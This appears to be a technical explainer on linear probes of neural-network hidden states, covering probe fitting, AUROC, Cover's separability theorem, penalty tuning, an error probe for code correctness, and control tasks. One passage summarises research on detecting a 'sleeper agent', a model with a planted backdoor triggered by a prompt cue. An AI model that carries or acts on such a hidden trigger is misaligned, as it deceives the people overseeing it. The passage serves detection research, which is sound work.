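# Whether linear probes of internal representations predict model errors

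## What linear probes are and what they are asked to predict

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations without changing the network. It takes these activations, a list of numbers from partway through the network's computation, and outputs the probability that something is true, such as that the word at this position is a verb or that the answer the network is about to give is wrong. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count probes among the most widely used tools for analysing what a network represents. Using probes to predict errors is more recent, and it is appealing because a language model's wrong answers often read as fluently as its right ones.

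### Layers, tokens and hidden states

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. It then passes the whole sequence of vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer updates the vector at every position in two steps. An attention step brings in information from other positions. A feed-forward step, a small network that researchers abbreviate as MLP, then transforms the vector at each position on its own. Both steps add their result to what was already there. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez and colleagues write the update at layer ℓ as

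h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h′_ℓ is the vector after the attention step. So the vector at layer 20 is the original token vector plus everything that the first 20 layers wrote to that position.

A hidden state is the vector that a model holds at one layer and one token position. A 36-layer model produces 7,200 of them when it processes a 200-token prompt, so anyone who fits a probe has to choose which to use. In the usual left-to-right models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at the third token does not depend on the fourth. Researchers often probe the last token of the prompt because it is the first position whose hidden state can reflect the entire question, and the model has not yet written any of its answer.

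### The probe itself

For a yes-or-no property, the probe is

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a number that shifts the result up or down. The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts w·h + b to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, h = (2, 1, −1), and training produced w = (0.8, −0.5, 0.3) and b = −0.3. Then w·h = 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8, adding b gives 0.5, and sigmoid(0.5) is about 0.62.

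Training a probe means finding the w and b whose probabilities best match the labels on a set of examples, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The hidden states with p = 0.5 form a flat surface (a hyperplane), and the probability the probe assigns to any other hidden state depends on which side of the surface it falls on and how far away it is. With several thousand weights and only a few hundred examples, such a surface can fit almost any labels, so only scores on held-out data are informative.

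The meaning of a linear probe's result depends on the label the probe predicts, and the same equation can be used with very different labels. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), the label is whether a multiple-choice option is correct. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the same equation, but its label is whether transplanting a hidden state from a run with step-by-step reasoning into a run where the model answers directly recovers the right answer.

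### Alain and Bengio's thermometers

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, traces probing to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict linguistic properties. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied the idea to image classifiers and gave it its name. They fitted a separate linear classifier to the features at each layer, with softmax in place of sigmoid to handle many classes, and measured how well each one predicted the class of the image. They compared the probes to thermometers that take readings at many places at once without disturbing what they measure.

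Alain and Bengio's main result concerns ResNet-50, an image classifier with 16 residual blocks, which they tested on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. A probe on the input got 99% of validation images wrong. The error was 94% after the first block, 76% after the seventh, and 31% after the last, and the decline was almost perfectly steady. To keep the probes small, they pooled each channel over the image, which left 256 inputs for a probe on the first block and 2,048 for one on the last. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the wider input, but not all of it, because the error also fell across blocks of equal width, for example from 77% to 51% over the six blocks with 1,024 channels.

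A linear probe can often classify images more accurately from a later layer than from an earlier one, even though each layer is computed from the one before and so cannot contain more information about the image. Later layers change the form of the information. The raw pixels determine the class about as well as anything could, but no weighted sum of pixels recovers it, while a weighted sum of late features often does. Alain and Bengio's probes therefore measured how close the classes were to being linearly separable at each layer, meaning how close a hyperplane could come to dividing them without a mistake.

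Alain and Bengio probed a small network on handwritten digits before any training and found that its random layers already cut the probe's test error from 8% to 2%. A good probe score therefore doesn't prove that the network learned anything about the probed property. Alain and Bengio also built a deliberately bad 128-layer network with a shortcut that bypassed the first half. The network trained successfully, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed half, which the training loss alone would not have revealed.

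Alain and Bengio used the images' true classes as labels in all these experiments. They did not train a probe to predict when the network's prediction was wrong.

### Concept probes and error probes

The two kinds of probe that matter here differ in their labels. A concept probe's label is a property of the input. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions about images, and uses a standard set of concept probes as one of its baselines. This set has a linear classifier for each attribute value, such as "red", at each layer, trained to tell from the hidden states whether the object in the picture has that attribute. The labels come from human annotations of the images.

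An error probe is trained to predict whether the model's own answer is wrong. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), the probe takes as input the hidden state at the last prompt token of a programming task, before the model writes any code. The label is whether the resulting code passes unit tests.

You can reuse concept labels across models, because a traffic light in a photograph is red whichever model processes it. Error labels depend on both the question and the model's answer, so some of them will change if you use a different model or even sample a second answer from the same one.

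### AUROC, worked by hand

Most studies of error probes report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, sometimes shortened to AUC). For an error probe, this is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one.

For example, a probe might give error scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 to three wrong answers, and 0.5 and 0.2 to two right ones. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one makes six pairs. The AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Here the wrong answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

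AUROC suits error prediction because it does not depend on how common errors are. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, 17% of the transplanted states from one of the models recovered the answer. A probe that always predicted failure would be 83% accurate there but have an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level.

AUROC doesn't measure whether the scores are accurate as probabilities. Dividing all five scores above by ten would make the probabilities far too low but leave the AUROC unchanged. AUROC also doesn't measure performance at a particular threshold. If you flagged every answer with a score above 0.45, you would catch two of the three errors and raise one false alarm. With so few answers, a single pair in the wrong order changes the AUROC by 0.17, so an AUROC from a small test set needs an error bar.

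### Predictors that need no hidden states

The probe in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* reached an AUROC of 0.881 on held-out programming tasks, averaged over 50 random splits of the data. That score is less impressive than it sounds, because prompt length alone reached 0.657. Prompt length is a confound because it predicts the label and the probe could be picking it up from the hidden state. Before fitting the probe, the study therefore subtracted from each coordinate of the hidden state the part that prompt length explains linearly.

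Length is only the crudest rival. An output baseline is any error predictor that uses only what is available without hidden states, and there are four common ones:

- Stated confidence: ask the model how sure it is, for example as a percentage, and use the number it gives.
- Token probabilities: use the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of its own answer, often as an average of their logarithms.
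- Agreement among repeated samples: put the same question to the model several times and measure how often the answers coincide.
- A text classifier: train a separate classifier on the wording of the question, the answer or both.

Baselines that use only a model's outputs can predict errors well, and hidden states may not supply what they miss. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) starts from the observation that long solutions, and solutions with low token probabilities, are wrong more often. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little to predictions across questions once the baseline also included question difficulty, but they still helped to distinguish between two answers to the same question. An error probe's AUROC is therefore hard to interpret without the AUROC of a decent output baseline on the same questions.

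### Three claims that need different evidence

Reports of probe results often conflate three claims: that a concept is decodable, that a probe's score predicts the model's errors, and that the model uses the information the probe detects. Either of the first two can be true without the third.

To show that a concept is decodable, a concept probe must do well on held-out inputs and clearly outperform suitable controls, such as the same probe trained on arbitrary labels. Failure is much weaker evidence than success, because information that a linear probe misses may still be there in another form. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes work in which a non-linear probe recovered the syntactic structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

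For error prediction the evidence is different: graded answers from the model itself, an AUROC on questions that played no part in fitting the probe, and a comparison with output baselines. No account of the mechanism is necessary. Barez and colleagues give a good example of how far prediction can get without one. Researchers had a "sleeper agent", a model with a deliberately planted habit of misbehaving whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. They built a linear detector from contrasting prompts that had nothing to do with the trigger, such as a "yes" and a "no" to the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous. Its AUROC for triggered behaviour was above 0.99. The researchers' explanation was that triggered and untriggered hidden states lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. That is excellent detection, and it gives no reason to think that the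 misbehaviour runs through the particular direction they chose. (Ordinary mistakes are probably harder to detect than a planted backdoor.)

Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires an intervention. Researchers remove the probe's direction from the hidden state, or replace that component with the one from a different input, and check whether the model's output changes. Belinkov reports an experiment in which removing linguistic properties that probes could decode well did not necessarily do much damage to the model's word predictions. If the output doesn't change, the model may still use the information, since it may be stored in more than one place.

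*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) shows that a model can output the wrong value even when the right one is decodable from its internal representations. On trials where the model had output the wrong value, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right one with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times chance. This is not yet an error predictor. If the right value is decodable on both correct and incorrect trials, decoding it does not distinguish between them. To predict errors, you would have to compare the probe's output with the model's answer, and trust the probe more than the model when they disagree.

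### The parts of a vision-language model

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are convenient for studying where information is lost because many of them consist of separately built parts. A vision encoder cuts the image into patches and produces a vector for each. These vectors generally do not have the size or form that the language model requires, so a projector converts them. In early versions of LLaVA, a widely studied open model, the projector was a single matrix; later versions use a small network. The converted vectors, called visual tokens, enter the language model in the same sequence as the tokens of the question. In most such models the visual tokens come first, so their hidden states contain information from the image but none from the question, as Veikherman and colleagues point out.

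The interface, where one component passes its representation to another, here runs from the vision encoder's output through the projector to the language model's input. Researchers can put probes on both sides of it. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) uses separate linear probes for the vision encoder, the language model's image positions and its text positions. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) tests whether models can transcribe a grid, and compares their written answers with what a small convolutional probe recovers from the encoder before the projector. The written test includes proprietary GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models, but the probing covers only the open-weight ones. Probing requires access to a model's internals, which most researchers don't have for proprietary models.

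In an example from Veikherman and colleagues, a picture shows a red traffic light and the model answers "green". This is a representation failure if the model never encoded the colour, and a utilisation failure if it encoded the colour but still answered wrongly. The answer is the same in both cases, but probes before and after the projector, which connects the encoder to the language model, can help to tell them apart. If "red" is decodable from the encoder's output but not from the language model's visual tokens, the projector has lost the colour or turned it into a form that a linear probe can't recover. If "red" is decodable from both, the error probably arises later, when the language model uses its visual tokens to produce an answer.

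## Collecting labels and fitting a probe that is not separable by chance

Comparing probes from different parts of a model is useful only if each probe generalizes to new examples. This is hard to ensure when a probe has thousands of weights and only a few hundred labelled answers to fit, because it can then classify its training data perfectly even if the labels are random.

### How many labellings a hyperplane can separate

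Take N hidden states with d coordinates each, and give each one of two labels, such as "right" or "wrong". There are 2^N ways to do this. Suppose the points are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four lie in a plane, and so on up to no d + 1 on a hyperplane. Then the fraction of labellings that some hyperplane separates is

2^(1−N) × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

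where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n, and is zero if k is larger than n.

The information theorist Thomas Cover published this result, now named after him, in 1965. He had already proved it in a 1964 report for the US Air Force, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, where he credited several earlier authors with equivalent results. He counted only hyperplanes through the origin, which correspond to probes with b = 0, whereas the formula above allows any b. *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023) points out that allowing any b is the same as adding one dimension to Cover's count, because b acts like the weight on an extra coordinate that always equals 1.

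*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) explains the proof, which adds one point at a time. Three points in a plane have 8 possible labellings, and a line can separate all of them. When a fourth point is added, each of these labellings leads to two new ones if a line that separates the first three points correctly can also pass through the fourth, because shifting the line slightly to either side puts the new point in either class. If no such line exists, only one label for the new point works. A suitable line exists for 6 of the 8, so a line can separate 6 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 14 of the 16 labellings of four points. The formula gives the same fraction, 2^(−3) × (1 + 3 + 3) = 7/8. If the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral, the two labellings that fail are those in which opposite corners match and neighbours differ.

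When N is at most d + 1, the sum in the formula includes every way of choosing from N − 1 things, so it equals 2^(N−1). The fraction is then 1, meaning a hyperplane can separate every labelling. When N = 2(d + 1), the sum includes half of these choices, so the fraction is 1/2. For example, six points in a plane have 64 labellings, and lines separate 32 of them.

The fraction is also the probability of getting at most d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin, so when d is large it falls abruptly as N grows. With 2,560 coordinates, a hyperplane can separate every labelling of up to 2,561 points. It can separate about 96% of labellings at 5,000 points, half at 5,122 and about 4% at 5,250. Cover described the halfway point as a capacity of two random patterns per adjustable weight.

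Hidden states are not always in general position. For instance, chat prompts often end with the same marker, so before the first layer the vectors at the last position are identical and no hyperplane can separate any two of them. A lemma in *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) gives Cover's number as an upper limit for any set of points. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that the exact number is harder to find for points not in general position.

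With 500 examples in 2,560 dimensions, perfect accuracy on the training data is no evidence that the labels are related to the hidden states. With 10,000 examples it would be strong evidence, because a hyperplane can almost never separate that many randomly labelled points.

Cover also considered how separating hyperplanes classify a new point. If N is at most d, then however you label the training points, one separating hyperplane puts the new point in the first class and another puts it in the second. Perfect training accuracy therefore doesn't determine the probe's answer to any new question. Cover explicitly left out of his analysis that points of the same class may cluster together and that training methods tend to place the hyperplane in the middle of the gap between classes. When a probe does well on new examples, it is because of factors like these.

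### Why unpenalised weights grow without limit

Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, minimises the average of

log(1 + exp(−y(w·h + b)))

over the training examples, where y is +1 for one label and −1 for the other. If a hyperplane separates the data, some w and b make y(w·h + b) positive for every example. Doubling both leaves the hyperplane where it is but lowers the loss on every example. The loss gets closer and closer to zero as the weights grow, and never reaches it, so there is no best solution.

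A probe with one weight w and no bias b, trained on two examples (h = 1, labelled +1, and h = −1, labelled −1), has an average loss of log(1 + e^(−w)). This loss keeps falling as w grows, from 0.31 at w = 1 to 0.0067 at w = 5 and 0.00005 at w = 10. The weights you get therefore depend partly on when the optimiser stops. The probabilities will also be close to 0 or 1 on the training data, however weak the real evidence is.

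*RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the main reason for using an L2 penalty, which adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows with the size of the weights, so the loss has a minimum at finite weights. In the one-weight example, λ = 0.1 gives w ≈ 1.63 and a probability of 0.84 for the positive example, while λ = 0.01 gives w ≈ 3.36 and a probability of 0.97.

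With a single weight, the penalty changes the probabilities but not the order of the scores, so the AUROC stays the same. With thousands of weights, it also changes the direction of w, and therefore the ranking. Gao and colleagues analyse this in an idealised model where the hidden states are Gaussian and the labels depend on one true direction. They split the fitted w into a part along the true direction, with length α, and a noise part at right angles to it, with length σ. For a given strength of signal, accuracy on new examples depends only on the ratio α/σ. Two probes trained on separate samples would have a cosine similarity of about α²/(α² + σ²), which is 0.5 if the two parts are equally long and 0.8 if the true part is twice as long. A penalty can help by suppressing the noise, but accuracy doesn't always rise with λ, so λ has to be tuned.

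### Simpler alternatives to a penalised probe

The simplest alternative is the difference of means. You subtract the average hidden state of one class from that of the other, use the result as w, and put the threshold halfway between the two averages. This method needs no tuning and cannot diverge. Logistic regression approaches the same direction under a very strong penalty. When all the weights are close to zero, the probe gives every example nearly the same probability, so the loss falls fastest in the direction of the difference between the class means.

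The difference of means ignores correlations between coordinates, so it can't cancel variation that two coordinates share for reasons unrelated to the label. Logistic regression can, by subtracting one coordinate from the other. The difference of means makes most sense when there are only a few dozen examples, or when you need a direction that hardly changes from one sample to the next.

Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces the number of dimensions instead. It finds the directions along which the hidden states vary most, and you fit the probe on the first few dozen or few hundred of them. This can make chance separation much less likely. By Cover's formula, a hyperplane can separate about 99% of the labellings of 355 points in 200 dimensions, but only about 0.2% in 150. However, PCA ignores the labels, so it may discard a low-variance direction that carries the property you are interested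 in.

Standardising the coordinates (giving each a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1) does not change whether a probe can separate the labels by chance. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*: a linear transformation followed by a shift leaves linear separability unchanged, provided it never merges distinct points. Standardising is still important before applying a penalty, because otherwise a coordinate with large values needs only a small weight to have a large effect, and the penalty barely restrains it.

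### RAPTOR and the value of tuning the penalty

Gao and colleagues call their method RAPTOR, short for "ridge-adaptive logistic probe" (ridge is another name for the L2 penalty). They use 64% of the examples for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing. They standardise the data with the training examples' means and standard deviations, fit the probe with 100 penalty strengths, and keep the one with the highest validation accuracy. They then refit on the training and validation examples together, multiplying the penalty strength, λ, by 0.8. The loss is an average, so leaving λ unchanged would make the penalty heavier relative to the total loss in the larger sample.

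Gao and colleagues tested RAPTOR on six instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The six datasets covered concepts such as sentiment, sarcasm, hate speech and the truth of factual statements. Because these were concept probes, the results show how well the fitting methods work but not how well any of them predicts a model's errors. The table gives test accuracy at the layer with the best validation accuracy, averaged over the 36 combinations of model and dataset. It also gives stability for 18 of those combinations, which they measured by refitting each probe 20 times, leaving out a random fifth of the data each time, and computing the cosine similarity between the resulting directions.

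| Method | Accuracy at best layer | Stability (median) |
|---|---|---|
| RAPTOR | 86.6% | 0.90 |
| xRFM, a non-linear method | 86.4% | 0.70 |
| GCS, which models a concept as a distribution over directions | 84.9% | 0.95 |
| Logistic regression with a fixed penalty | 83.6% | 0.81 |
| Difference of means | 82.7% | 0.99 |

RAPTOR and xRFM are effectively tied on accuracy: RAPTOR was ahead in 16 of the 36 combinations and level in one. RAPTOR was faster to train, though, and it produces a single direction. (The stability scores for xRFM use different coordinates from the others, so that comparison is rough.)

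The fixed-penalty row is more useful for someone fitting an ordinary probe. It differs from RAPTOR only in that λ is always 1 divided by the number of training examples, which is equivalent to the default in the scikit-learn software library. Fixing the penalty there lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points on average and by nearly 8 in the worst case. Accuracy did not drop on an easy dataset about cities, where almost every method scored about 99%. On a dataset of common claims, the fixed-penalty probe was less accurate than the difference of means for all six models, so a badly chosen penalty can be worse than no fitting at all.

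Gao and colleagues also checked how often their training data were separable. For each of the six datasets and each layer of a 28-layer model that they do not name, they trained a linear classifier with almost no penalty and looked for zero training errors. They found them in 152 of 168 dataset-layer pairs, ranging from 22 of 28 layers on the CounterFact dataset of factual statements to all 28 on sarcasm. They treat the test as a diagnostic because some of the fits did not converge. A classifier with no training errors proves that the data are separable, but a fit can miss such a classifier when one exists, so 152 may be too low. You should therefore expect near-perfect training accuracy from a lightly penalised probe, before considering whether the labels mean anything.

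### Labelling answers and splitting by question

Carlo Di Cicco's *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* illustrates the whole procedure for an error probe, from labels to final score. Di Cicco gave 444 programming tasks from the LiveCodeBench benchmark to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model with 36 layers and 2,560 coordinates per hidden state. The model's first attempt passed the unit tests on 178 tasks and failed on 266. He probed the hidden state at the last prompt token.

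Unit tests remove the need for human judgement, but the labels still depend on the set-up. Di Cicco limited each attempt to 1,024 tokens, and a program that is cut off halfway fails its tests even if the model's approach was correct. Some answers may therefore have been labelled wrong only because they were too long. Anyone running a similar study could mark the answers that hit the limit and check whether the result holds without them.

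It also helps to count the rarer label before fitting a probe. Di Cicco had hoped to test whether the change in hidden state between a failed attempt and a repair attempt predicts a successful repair. The model fixed only 14 of its 266 failures on the first try, and he decided that 14 successes were too few to estimate a direction in 2,560 dimensions. Cover's count implies that a hyperplane could have separated those 14 from the other 252 even if the hidden states held no information about repairs.

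The next step is to split the data so that no question appears in both the training and test sets. If you sample ten answers to every question and probe the last prompt token, all ten answers have the same hidden state there. Splitting the answers at random will put copies of that vector in both sets, and a probe can then score well by memorising which questions the model tends to get wrong. Di Cicco avoided this by using one answer per task. Paraphrases and questions about the same person or place cause the same problem, so those should stay together too.

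Careless splitting can distort a comparison unexpectedly. In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues split CounterFact by individual statement, and RAPTOR beat xRFM by 1.94 percentage points. When they kept all statements about the same subject together, the lead shrank to 0.01 points (95% confidence interval −0.59 to 0.61). Surprisingly, both methods became more accurate, xRFM by over 3 points, possibly because the dataset contains true and false statements about the same subject, so a flexible method that had learned the label of one would tend to get the other wrong.

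### Choosing the layer and penalty by nested cross-validation

In each of 50 random splits, Di Cicco used about 355 tasks for training and 89 for testing, with the same proportion of passes in both. He standardised the hidden states, kept enough principal components to cover 95% of the variance, and fitted a logistic regression with an L2 penalty. He computed the means, standard deviations and principal components from the training tasks alone. Computing them on the full dataset would leak information about the test tasks into the probe.

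Di Cicco considered eight layers (29 to 36) and five penalties, which makes 40 combinations. Reporting the best test score from all 40 would overstate how well the probe works on new tasks, because each score is partly luck and the highest is likely to be one of the luckier ones.

Nested cross-validation avoids this by making the choice using only the training data. Di Cicco divided each set of 355 training tasks into five parts. For each combination of layer and penalty, he trained on four parts and measured the AUROC on the fifth, repeating this until each part had been held out once. He then refitted the combination with the best average on all 355 tasks and scored it once on the 89 test tasks. This takes 200 small fits and one refit per split, or about 10,000 fits in total, which requires little computation for models of this size.

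Cover's theorem implies that a hyperplane can separate 355 points in 2,560 dimensions under any labelling. (Di Cicco does not report how many components PCA kept, so the data may not have stayed separable after that step.) The theorem applies only to the points used to fit the probe, so it does not explain the test AUROC of 0.881. If the labels had been random, the training accuracy could still have been perfect, but the test AUROC would have averaged about 0.5. You can check this for your own probe by shuffling the labels and rerunning the whole pipeline, including the choice of layer and penalty. Selectivity, a measure used for concept probes, relies on a similar comparison with arbitrary labels.

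The best layer varied across the 50 splits. Layer 30 scored highest in 16 splits and layer 29 in 13, with the rest spread over the other six layers. The choice hardly mattered, because the average cross-validated AUROC only ranged from 0.873 to 0.878 across the eight layers. The 0.881 is therefore a score for the whole procedure and does not show that correctness is stored at layer 30.

The winning settings were often at the edge of what Di Cicco tried. Layer 29 was the earliest layer he saved, so an earlier one might have done as well or better. The most frequent winning combination also used the strongest of his five penalties. RAPTOR's range extends to a penalty ten times stronger on the same scale. When the best value is at the end of the range, the usual remedy is to extend the range and rerun the selection.

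Di Cicco reports an average of 0.881 over 50 splits, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.008. This implies that single splits typically differed from the average by about 0.03, so a study that reported only one split could easily have found 0.85 or 0.91. The interval also understates the uncertainty for new tasks, because all 50 splits reuse the same 444 tasks.

### Regressing out prompt length

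To remove the confound of prompt length, Di Cicco fitted a separate linear regression for each of the 2,560 coordinates, using only the training tasks:

predicted h_j = a_j + c_j × (number of prompt tokens)

He subtracted the coordinate's predicted value from its actual value in both the training and test tasks, then ran the full nested procedure on the residuals. He also trained several models on prompt length alone.

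| Input to the predictor | Test AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.881 |
| Hidden state with prompt length regressed out | 0.842 |
| Prompt length, logistic regression | 0.657 |
| Prompt length, small neural network | 0.657 |
| Prompt length, gradient boosting | 0.649 |
| Prompt length, random forest | 0.642 |

Regressing out length removes only its linear effect. If a coordinate tracks the square of the length, for example, part of that signal will remain and a linear probe could use it. But the models in the last three rows can learn curved relationships between length and correctness, and none of them scored above 0.657, so length in any form is unlikely to account for the 0.842.

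The method can also remove too much. If longer tasks tend to be harder, subtracting everything that varies with length removes part of whatever the hidden state encodes about difficulty. So the drop from 0.881 to 0.842 isn't an exact measure of how much of the original score was due to length.

### What prompt length leaves out

The study's biggest gap is that it doesn't control for task difficulty. LiveCodeBench labels its tasks easy, medium or hard, and Di Cicco mixed all three. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 easy tasks, 30 of 100 medium tasks and 10 of 100 hard tasks. These numbers are invented, but the overall pass rate is 40%, the same as in his data. A predictor that used only the difficulty label, giving harder tasks a higher error score, would have an AUROC of 0.82 without any information about which tasks within a group the model will fail. Di Cicco's probe may have picked up how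 hard a task looks rather than the model's own ability to solve it.

You could compute the AUROC separately within the easy, medium and hard tasks, or add the difficulty label to the baseline alongside prompt length. The same checks would help with other properties of the task, such as the programming site it came from or the type of algorithm it requires. A linear probe can use any property that is decodable from the hidden state and related to the pass rate, and Di Cicco controlled for only one such property.

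He also tested only one model, with 4 billion parameters, on one benchmark.

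## Testing whether a concept is encoded, and whether the model uses it

Scoring a probe on held-out examples guards against chance separation in high dimensions, but a probe can do well on new examples even if the model doesn't encode the concept. For instance, a part-of-speech probe predicts whether each word is a noun, a verb and so on. Most English words are nearly always the same part of speech, so a probe that memorised one label per word would get most words right in new sentences, even if the model represented nothing about their grammar.

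### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by memorising. They gave each distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn from the real task's 45 tags in roughly their real proportions, and relabelled every occurrence of the word in the corpus with that tag. If "run" drew "adjective", it counted as an adjective in every sentence. To do well on this control task, a probe has to identify the word from the hidden state and remember its tag. It can only guess the tags of words that were not in the training data.

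The labels in a control task have to be random across words but fixed for each word. Barez and colleagues describe control tasks more loosely, as assigning random labels to inputs. If every occurrence of a word got a fresh random label, no probe could beat chance on held-out data, so the task wouldn't measure a probe's ability to memorise.

Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo, an older language model that produces a vector for each word based on its context. By default, their multilayer probes had 1,000 units in each hidden layer.

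| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Accuracy on the real task was not enough to choose between these probes. The default multilayer probes learned arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so their 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced that accuracy and made memorising arbitrary tags much harder. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of the probe's inputs and hidden units during training, was the most popular way to restrict probes at the time, but it did not reliably help. Linear probes can also memorise, since even the most restricted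 one got 64% of the arbitrary tags right.

Low selectivity isn't always a reason to reject a probe. In finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3% accuracy, against 89.0% for the simplest probe, but its accuracy on the control task was slightly higher than 92.3%. Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher might still prefer the more accurate probe here, because a simpler one may be unable to extract some information about sentence structure.

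A more basic problem is that control accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model, and the probe scored 74.48% on arbitrary tags. This made it the least selective probe in the study by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but a different test had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on a control task can come only from the probe. If that were true, the probe should learn the arbitrary tags from any representation, however little information it contained.

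The same problem complicates comparisons between layers. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that word identity is harder to recover from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on grammar. Selectivity is easiest to interpret when you compare different probes on the same hidden states.

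Researchers still use the original control for tagging. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), for example, gives each distinct word in its dataset a random tag. Other kinds of label require a different control, designed around whatever shortcut the probe might exploit. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, the label is whether a transplanted hidden state recovers the right answer. The obvious shortcut is position, because states from early in the reasoning succeed more often. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so a probe can learn only which positions succeed more often.

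The study defines selectivity as the real probe's AUROC minus the control probe's. Against the second control, selectivity was positive for all 50 probes at the layers the study focuses on, and averaged 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. These probes therefore distinguished successful from failed states at the same position. A similar control for Di Cicco's code probe would shuffle the pass and fail labels within each difficulty level.

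### Description length

A probe's final accuracy doesn't show how much data the probe needed to reach it. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) therefore measure how many bits it takes to communicate the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.15 bits at p = 0.9.

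The receiver does not have the trained probe, so the measure has to include the cost of learning it. In the version called online coding, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block goes without any prediction. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on that block, use the predictions to encode the second block, retrain on both blocks, and so on. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − [log₂ p₁(block 2) + log₂ p₂(block 3) + … + log₂ p_(S−1)(block S)]

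where K is the number of classes, t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, S is the number of blocks, and p_i(block i+1) is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks gives to all the correct labels in the next one.

For example, take eight yes-or-no labels sent in blocks of two, two and four. The first block takes 2 bits. If a probe trained on that block gives each correct label in the second a probability of 0.7, the second block takes 2 × 0.515 = 1.03 bits. If a probe trained on all four labels then gives each correct label in the last block a probability of 0.9, that block takes 4 × 0.152 = 0.61 bits. The total is 3.64 bits, compared with 8 bits to send all eight labels without predictions. With a second set of hidden states, the probability might still be 0.5 after the first block but reach 0.9 after the second. The final probe would be just as good, but the total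 would be 4.61 bits because the probe needed more labels to learn the pattern.

The probe needs a penalty for this to work, because the early blocks are small and a single correct label takes about 10 bits to encode if the probe gives it a probability of 0.001. You also have to choose how to divide the data into blocks. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) describes a version that updates the model after every observation. Voita and Titov needed only ten probes, because they roughly doubled the training data each time, from 0.1% of the dataset to 50%.

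Voita and Titov repeated the tagging experiment with ELMo and a probe with two hidden layers. The table gives accuracy and online description length in thousands of bits (kbits).

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control | Description length, real / control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors, no context) | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 kbits |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 kbits |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 kbits |

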